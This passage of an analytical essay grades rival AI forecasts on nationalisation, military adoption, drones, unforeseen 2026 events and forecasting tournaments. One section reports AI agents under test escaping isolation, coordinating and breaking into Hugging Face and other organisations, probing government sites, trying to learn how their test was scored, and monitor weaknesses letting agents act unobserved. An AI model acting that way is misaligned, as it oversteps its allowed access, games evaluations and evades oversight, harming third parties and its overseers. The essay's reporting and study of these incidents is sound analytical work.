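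Full nationalisation remains a demand from outside government. Ackerman argued for it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Four months earlier, Adam Thierer had argued against government control or ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

### What would settle the forecast by the end of 2028

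The forecast would be right if, by 31 December 2028, the government had a programme to build AGI or superintelligence and its officials directed the main model development of at least one leading laboratory. The legal form wouldn't matter. Bigger contracts to use existing models, a 5% stake or a law that requires licences wouldn't be enough. The merger, the secure site and the trillions from Congress should get separate verdicts, because the government could start a project without them.

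Aschenbrenner's forecast will be wrong if the laboratories are still competing and choosing their own training runs when the date he gave passes, even if slower progress towards AGI is the reason. It would be a weak defence to suggest that a project exists in secret, as the Manhattan Project did, because outsiders would notice spending on that scale and the disappearance of so many leading researchers.

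### Verdicts on government control

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: some form of government AGI project by 2027–2028 | Not yet due | The government has used contracts and compulsory powers but directs no leading laboratory |
| Aschenbrenner: the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily | Not yet due | They remain competitors, and the Pentagon has excluded one of them |
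| Aschenbrenner: Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Not yet due | Private companies are paying for the buildout |
| Aschenbrenner: the core researchers move to a secure site | Not yet due | No such move is publicly known |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington's mood turns sombre around 2026 or 2027 | Cannot be scored | Some lawmakers are alarmed and the president is not; the claim sets no test |
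| Narayanan and Kapoor: governments should regulate AI mainly by its uses | Cannot be scored | This was mostly advice; the laws since then cover both uses and developers |

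## Did armed forces adopt AI as either camp expected?

By late 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's staff had used a general-purpose chatbot at work, and American forces had used cheap attack drones in combat for the first time. Neither development had visibly changed the balance of power between states. The normal-technology camp would have expected this, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose main military forecast applies only once someone has built superintelligence.

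### How a short lead could become a decisive one

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost only 31 of its own. He attributes this to better but not unfathomable technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

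His argument converts a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons, in effect by multiplication:

lead in weapons = lead in superintelligence × speed-up of military research

Aschenbrenner imagined a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than ten times. At ten times, a two-year lead in superintelligence would equal 20 years of weapons development, about the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But a seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models, would equal only about six years. For seven months to equal 20 years, progress would have to speed up 34 times. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might still be enough if AI improved so abruptly that one side had superhuman systems while the other had roughly human ones.

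New designs don't help an army until factories have built the weapons and soldiers have learned to use them. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build more robot factories, so that production would speed up along with research. He also thought hacking might disable an enemy's forces before the leading country had deployed its superintelligence widely. He acknowledged that unknown limits and frictions could slow all of this.

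The Gulf War may also be a poor guide to how much a technological lead helps. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition lost so few troops because it used advanced weapons against an enemy that made serious mistakes, such as preparing its positions badly. American Marines with older tanks also suffered few losses. If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would produce a less one-sided victory over a more skilful army.

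Nobody can test the main claim yet, but if AI is going to transform war, some signs should appear before superintelligence does. Models should become good at hacking, AI should speed up weapons research, autonomous drones should begin to operate in large groups, and armed forces should use the leading models in operations. Aschenbrenner gave no dates for these signs and expected some of them only after superintelligence, so their absence would be weak evidence against him.

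### What electricity did to armies and navies

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity instead. They argue that a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the computer, affects armed forces through many separate uses, and that its largest effects take decades. Much of the benefit is indirect, because the technology makes civilian industry more productive and industry supplies the army.

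Navies adopted submarines much faster than electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 to fit half of its battle fleet with central fire control. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

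Russia tests the argument about civilian industry. Before the First World War, its best submarines were as good as foreign ones, but it had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army had so few telephones and so little skill at encrypting messages that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a weak industrial base hinders the adoption of a general-purpose technology more than that of a single weapon like the submarine.

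If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that new technologies may now spread faster and that one historical case can't prove a general rule. Their theory implies that AI's first 15 years or so will bring many modest uses, a few effective weapons and heavy dependence on civilian companies, and that no country will get far ahead of its rivals in that period. Aschenbrenner could reply that AI may improve itself, which electric motors could not do.

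### Replicator and the drone shortage

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative meant to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The first phase would cost about $1 billion over two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the project by Hicks and Sherman.

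Replicator had apparently delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) attributes this to several current and former officials, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) to one former official, probably T.S. Allen, who had directed the project and spoke at an event the report links to. Aviation Today (2025) quotes Allen as saying that thousands more were on contract when he left in mid-2025, which he counted as "mission accomplished". The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on schedule when they left office in January 2025, and that they don't know whether it met its goal.

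Budgets and bureaucracy caused many of Replicator's known problems. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon unit in charge had no authority to classify information, so the project had no secrecy rules until the spring of 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect obstacles like these, and a more capable model wouldn't have removed them. But Hicks and Sherman also describe how officials sped up the project by running several approvals at once. The first systems reached troops about nine months after the announcement.

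A newer $1.1 billion programme, Drone Dominance, is meant to give every squad small attack drones. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it had ordered 30,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. But Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) counted only 20,000 on the programme's public scoreboard, because one winning company still had no contract. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted 1,040. Manufacturers had shipped nearly 2,000 more, so about a tenth of the planned 30,000 had left the factory. For comparison, observers estimated early in the war that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month.

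In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East during 2026. More than 24,000 of these are defences against drones and only about 1,300 are attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to start work by October 2027.

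The United States had better AI models than any other country but was learning about drones from countries with much weaker AI industries. It formed its first squadron of one-way attack drones in December 2025, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The squadron's drone, LUCAS, closely resembles Iran's Shahed. Shephard Media's *First confirmed US one‑way drone strike on Iran sharpens Pentagon UAV expansion* describes the drones' first use in combat, against Iran in 2026. A Ukrainian design won the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, while the runner-up scored 87.5.

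The American shortage of small drones fits Ding and Dafoe's argument about industry. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. But America lacked an electronics manufacturing industry, not an AI industry, so the shortage is weak evidence about who would benefit from better AI models.

### Drones that steer themselves

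Most AI in drones is narrow software that can recognise a vehicle or match the ground below to a map. It can't summarise an intelligence report as a chatbot can, and chatbots contribute nothing to the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Success with one kind of AI is therefore poor evidence about the other kind.

Ukraine has used narrow AI mainly to overcome jamming. An enemy jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone hits. With automatic guidance, the pilot chooses a target and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Wartime figures like these are rough, but with an improvement of that size, Ukraine would need several fewer drones for each target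 hit.

Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, a year in which it obtained nearly two million drones of all kinds. Adoption then grew. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

AI also competes with simpler solutions. The drone that won the Pentagon's competition trails up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so it has no radio link to jam and doesn't need AI to find its way. A person still chooses each drone's target, whether it uses a cable or automatic guidance, so both are far from the large autonomous swarms that Aschenbrenner described.

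### Chatbots at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. By comparison, the Pentagon said in November 2026 that it had invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the previous year.

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. The site had a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In May 2026, an official said the department had 1.5 million AI users, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, 2026). By July, the site had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

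Two reports from September give conflicting counts of GenAI.mil users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site at some point. That total is smaller than the weekly count reported a day later in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), though it should include everyone who used the site that week. The official may have repeated July's figure, or the two counts may define a user differently.

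About 500,000 people, or 17% of the department's personnel, used the site almost every day. The roughly comparable figure for American workers was 12% in November 2025, which suggests that military staff adopted chatbots at least as readily as civilians did. BGR reports that early users liked the site for writing memos, making slides and preparing award paperwork, but some doubted that it could do much more.

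The Pentagon also needed time to install products that already existed. It announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil but didn't add it until August. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told a conference that both the Pentagon and industry would find it hard to overcome a shortage of computing power. Broad use for routine tasks, with outside companies supplying the models, is close to what Ding and Dafoe would predict for the early years.

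### Language models in operations

There is much less evidence about AI's use in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026, citing unnamed people, that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again during strikes on Iran. Smith reports that in May the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said publicly that the department was embedding AI in its systems to help troops make faster and better decisions. Language models were therefore probably used in military operations, but nobody outside the government can tell how much they contributed.

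The results of those operations are also weak evidence of AI's military value. Venezuela and Iran were far weaker than the United States, which would probably have prevailed against both without a language model. Officials were also willing to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems during their dispute with Anthropic, so they evidently thought they could replace it.

Maven, a targeting system with more than 100,000 users, makes it harder to distinguish military use of general-purpose models from use of narrow ones. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It now combines many kinds of intelligence data and can include a language model, so a report that an operation used Maven doesn't show whether a chatbot, an image classifier or ordinary database software did the useful work.

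China's procurement notices offer a partial view of what its military wants. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were the largest suppliers, but private firms and civilian universities also won many contracts. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military organisations mentioned DeepSeek's models. These notices show the Chinese military is also buying AI from civilian industry, but not how well the products work or whether troops use them. Secret purchases don't appear in them.

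### Does skill at hacking give a state an advantage?

Hacking is the clearest early sign in Aschenbrenner's favour. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that a model could complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, and that summer AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Models can now do alone some work that once required a skilled team.

For a state, though, the advantage depends on what its rivals and targets can do. Chinese open models are only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If one country can attack with a new model in March and its rival has a similar one by September, the first has about six months to use its lead. A well-defended military network is also harder to attack than a company's, because its staff watch for intruders and can disconnect machines.

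Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. A simple calculation shows why better tools don't always favour the attacker. Suppose that the attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any particular flaw, and that they search independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

share of flaws the attacker can use = p × (1 − p)

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described how attackers benefit at first, and defenders later, as both sides get better at finding flaws. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9% of all flaws. That share rises to 25% when each side finds half, then falls back to 9% when each finds 90%.

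The calculation also shows when Aschenbrenner could be right. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only half, the attacker can use 45% of all the flaws. Armed forces run a lot of old software and can't easily take a radar or a warship out of service to update it, so they may repair flaws slowly even after finding them. A government with exclusive access to a much better model might then do serious damage. Proof that a state had gained a military advantage from AI hacking would require evidence that it had disabled an opponent's forces for long enough to matter, and that the opponent couldn't do the same in return. No such case is publicly known.

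### Verdicts on military use

Two rows below show grades for early signs implied by Aschenbrenner's argument. The Replicator goal was set by the Pentagon rather than either camp, but it is a test of how quickly a military can adopt autonomous systems when its leaders are in a hurry.

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive | Not yet due | Nobody has built a superintelligence |
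| Implied sign: models become capable hackers before superintelligence | Right | They succeed in tests and have broken into real systems, but no state is known to have gained a lasting advantage |
| Implied sign: AI greatly speeds up weapons research | Cannot be scored | Much of this research is secret, and no public measure exists |
| Aschenbrenner: superintelligence brings autonomous drone swarms | Not yet due | Today's guided drones still depend on people to choose targets |
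| Pentagon: Replicator fields multiple thousands of systems by August 2025 | Wrong on the public evidence | Officials spoke of hundreds; the exact number is classified |
| Ding and Dafoe: AI's largest military effects take decades, perhaps until the 2050s | Not yet due | Early use is broad and mostly routine, as they expected |
| Ding and Dafoe: armed forces depend on civilian industry to exploit AI | Right so far | Private companies supply the models, and a weak drone industry has held the United States back |
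| Ding: national advantage comes from wide diffusion, over decades | Cannot be scored | He set no deadline |

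## What did neither camp predict?

In 2026 AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, laboratories halted some of their training, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The heads of leading AI companies also asked for slower progress, but the American president refused to support this. Neither camp had made a dated forecast of any of these events, although each had mentioned parts of them in passing.

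Grading each event only against what each camp published in 2023 and 2024 helps avoid hindsight bias. The grade is "absent" if the camp's main texts never raised the event, "mentioned without a date" if they raised it as a possibility, and "contradicted" if they led readers to expect the opposite. A mention without a date earns little credit, because it could hardly have turned out wrong. Essays from 2025 can show what a writer had been assuming, but they don't change the grade.

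### Agents that broke out of their tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In an independent review published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

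Anthropic was affected too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes milder cases from the same summer. Some OpenAI agents found developer keys for Education Department data but collected only public information. Others went beyond their instructions by taking public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere on the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

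Aschenbrenner had listed AI "autonomously hacking critical systems" among the demonstrations that would frighten Washington, so the AGI-race camp had mentioned the event, though without a date. But he expected such a demonstration to convince officials that AI was a decisive weapon. *Situational Awareness* also discusses AI escaping its owners' control, but there he meant superintelligence, and the agents of July 2026 were nowhere near that. He also thought ordinary training would usually produce well-behaved models, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his view that deep learning "often just 'does the thing we meant'".

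Narayanan and Kapoor had worried about a different danger from AI assistants. In March 2023 they warned on their blog that human attackers could hijack assistants and make them leak personal data or take harmful actions. Their main texts of those years don't mention an agent attacking a third party without anyone's orders. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, states the underlying assumption that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. It also argues that keeping AI under control doesn't "even seem particularly hard". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so the harm came before any release.

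AI safety researchers had expected failures of this kind for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Amodei, described systems that score well in ways their designers never intended, or do damage while pursuing a goal. OpenAI's safety report on o1, from September 2024, described a small example. The target in a hacking exercise failed to start because of a set-up mistake, and the model found a way into the system running the exercise and got the answer from there. Neither document gave a date for something worse or described hundreds of agents acting together.

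The normal-technology camp's best reply is that these were ordinary engineering faults, and OpenAI's account supports this. The company blamed another escape in September on a configuration error. It then had teams of agents attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Programmers had fixed the source code in February without realising the flaw was dangerous, and had not released a new version. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

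Independent reviewers were less reassuring. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

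The engineering reply explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. Most software flaws do no harm until a person looks for them. In these cases the agents being tested looked for the flaws themselves, and in July hundreds of copies worked together. Repairing each flaw is still ordinary work, but laboratories have to do it while the systems they test get better at finding new ones.

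In Aschenbrenner's defense, he wrote that the laboratories had not shown the competence or seriousness that their own promises required, and the badly configured tests support that criticism. But he mostly proposed protection against spies, which does little to contain an AI agent.

### Laboratories that stopped, briefly

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

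OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon reported that the company made the decision on the 25th, hours after it disclosed the incidents on government websites. OpenAI links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access on the 20th. The company resumed training on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, so it must have been counting from the 20th. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

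Situational Awareness assumed that the companies would race until the state stepped in. Aschenbrenner wrote that competition "could push all of them to simply race through the intelligence explosion". He had reasons to think so. Three weeks before his essay appeared, OpenAI dissolved his former team, which was responsible for controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In March 2023 an open letter had asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none did. Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company four months later.

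The AGI-race camp mentioned pauses but gave no dates for them. Aschenbrenner thought developers might need to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or put off a training run for three months if safety tests gave ambiguous results. He thought these decisions would need a government project, or at least coordination among the laboratories. Anthropic, Amodei's company, had promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported, but paused some training that summer anyway.

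The normal-technology camp did not forecast that a laboratory would pause, and its members disagreed about whether laboratories should. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, while Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for focusing on speculative dangers and neglecting present ones.

Both camps can fit these pauses into their accounts. The slow-diffusion camp can point out that makers of normal technologies also pause when they find a fault, as carmakers do when they stop a production line. The AGI-race camp can answer that pauses lasting weeks change little. OpenAI's two pauses came to about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the shorter delay that Aschenbrenner imagined and an eighth of China's seven-month lag. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a complete standstill of 25 days would leave that length about 13% lower than otherwise. The real effect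 was smaller because OpenAI didn't stop all its work and still introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

So the pauses are weak evidence against a long race. But they show that a laboratory will give up some time and a planned product without a government order, which Aschenbrenner gave little reason to expect. A pause long enough for a competitor to catch up would be a much harder test of his assumption, and no leading company had made one by December.

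### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced two agreements on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the countries would hold regular talks on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Both governments confirmed the channel the next day, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

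Aschenbrenner had called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", reasoning from nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to large cuts because each would keep thousands of warheads. If one side cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still destroy it. If both had cut to near zero, a few hundred extra warheads would have given the cheater complete superiority, so neither side could have safely trusted an agreement. Situational Awareness argues that an AI treaty would resemble disarmament to near zero, because a country that secretly resumed work could gain a decisive lead in months. Aschenbrenner expected a bargain with China only once America was clearly going to win.

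An incident channel doesn't contradict this argument, since neither country gives up anything by warning the other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The AGI-race camp should therefore be graded "absent". Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* also had the bargain with adversaries come after democracies had secured their lead.

Aschenbrenner missed this possibility because he believed that governments alarmed enough about AI to discuss safety would also be too afraid of falling behind to cooperate. In 2026 Trump thought fears of AI were overblown, yet he agreed to talks while China's models were only months behind. Perhaps he found it easier to agree because he didn't think the next few months of AI progress would decide the balance of power.

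The channel also had precedents. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China should discuss limits on AI. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, three weeks before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. A forecast that such talks would continue would have been more accurate than either camp's.

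The contacts continued after September. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November for his third meeting of the year with Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. His aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the presidents met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi told Trump that they should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

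This understanding is broader but vaguer than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to define a major military action or how much human involvement is enough. No public report of a separate formal round of the dialogue had appeared by 4 December, so the Shenzhen summit may have been the promised November meeting.

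The United States and China kept competing while they talked. In the week of the summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

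Neither camp forecast such talks. Aschenbrenner's camp can fairly say that they are too limited to stop a race, while the normal-technology camp can point out that rivals often cooperate over accidents. After Chernobyl in 1986, dozens of countries signed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The AI channel looks more like that convention than like arms control, if somebody uses it when an accident happens.

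### Cautious companies and an unworried president

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". AI employees asked for coordination in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

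Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". His statements in November were less consistent. According to VOA, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that AI had "some bad elements" and people had to be careful with it. That same week, Mint reported, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

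Aschenbrenner had expected the opposite, that competition would drive the companies forward and frightened officials would take charge, "regardless of the Administration". Of the four developments, only this one contradicts his account, at least so far. He could reply that he also predicted a late and clumsy government response, and that Washington still has two years before his deadline. The political mood may be changing. Trump's party suffered losses in November's midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves.

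Narayanan and Kapoor did not forecast this reversal. They could argue that commercial motives make it less surprising, since the leading laboratories spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a joint slowdown would cut their costs and protect them from newcomers. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because OpenAI gave up a planned release, and talk of slower progress helped push AI shares down shortly before Anthropic went public.

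The companies' half of the reversal was visible early. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training computation. Each company would prefer to slow down only if the others do, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Governments normally solve problems like this. Aschenbrenner understood the need for coordination but assumed that the US government would want to provide it.

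Forecasters often predict technical progress more accurately than social change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo conceded to one of them that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Social change can be harder to predict because an election can bring in a president with different views on AI, while a trend in computing power can continue for years.

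### Grades on 4 December 2026

| Development | AGI-race camp | Normal-technology camp | Who else had raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into outside organisations | Mentioned without a date | Absent; the warnings concerned hijacked assistants | AI safety researchers, from 2016 |
| Laboratories pause training by their own decision | Mentioned without a date | Absent as a forecast, though Marcus asked for a pause | Signatories of the March 2023 letter, as a request |
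| The United States and China open a channel for AI incidents | Absent; Aschenbrenner dismissed only a treaty | Absent | Kissinger and Allison in 2023, as a recommendation for talks |
| Company leaders ask for a slower pace and the president refuses | Contradicted so far | Absent | Altman in 2023, for the companies' half |

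## Did forecasters who gave probabilities do better?

Most essays in both camps contain few probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were. Other people made numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough of their questions have resolved to allow a comparison. Even forecasters with excellent records greatly underestimated how well AI would do on exams, and experts in the field did only somewhat better.

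### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions, or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so their answers provide a baseline that predates both camps' forecasts.

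By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
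| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Brier scores for that question, where lower is better, are:

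superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50%.

These scores make the two groups look more alike than they were, since the experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely. Another way to compare them comes from an early 2022 bet between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested that someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if AI succeeded (16 ÷ 8), and give Christiano 1.1 times the weight if it failed (92 ÷ 84). He added that it would also be reasonable to adjust the weights much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

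By the same rule, the gold medal favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1. If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have been favoured by only 1.07 to 1. A forecaster who gives an event a very low probability loses far more credit if it happens than they gain if it doesn't.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, because they expected faster change in both fields. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure, but the real amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term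 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is encouraging for Aschenbrenner's method, since he mostly extended trends, but it is not evidence for or against his more unusual claims, such as the government project.

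### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied in October 2023, or 15% of those it reached. Each respondent answered questions about four of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year, even if none chose to.

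Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to find the year when each task had a 50% chance of being feasible. Several of those tasks can now be checked, at least roughly:

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | State on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Probably met; coding agents complete longer tasks |
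| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | By 2028 | Probably met; agents can do the engineering for research projects |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Early 2030s | Met in November 2025, by DeepSeek's account |
| Find and repair a security flaw in widely used open-source software | Early 2030s | Probably met in August 2025, in a US government contest for automated systems |
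| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Partly met; a conference workshop, which is less selective, accepted one in 2025 |

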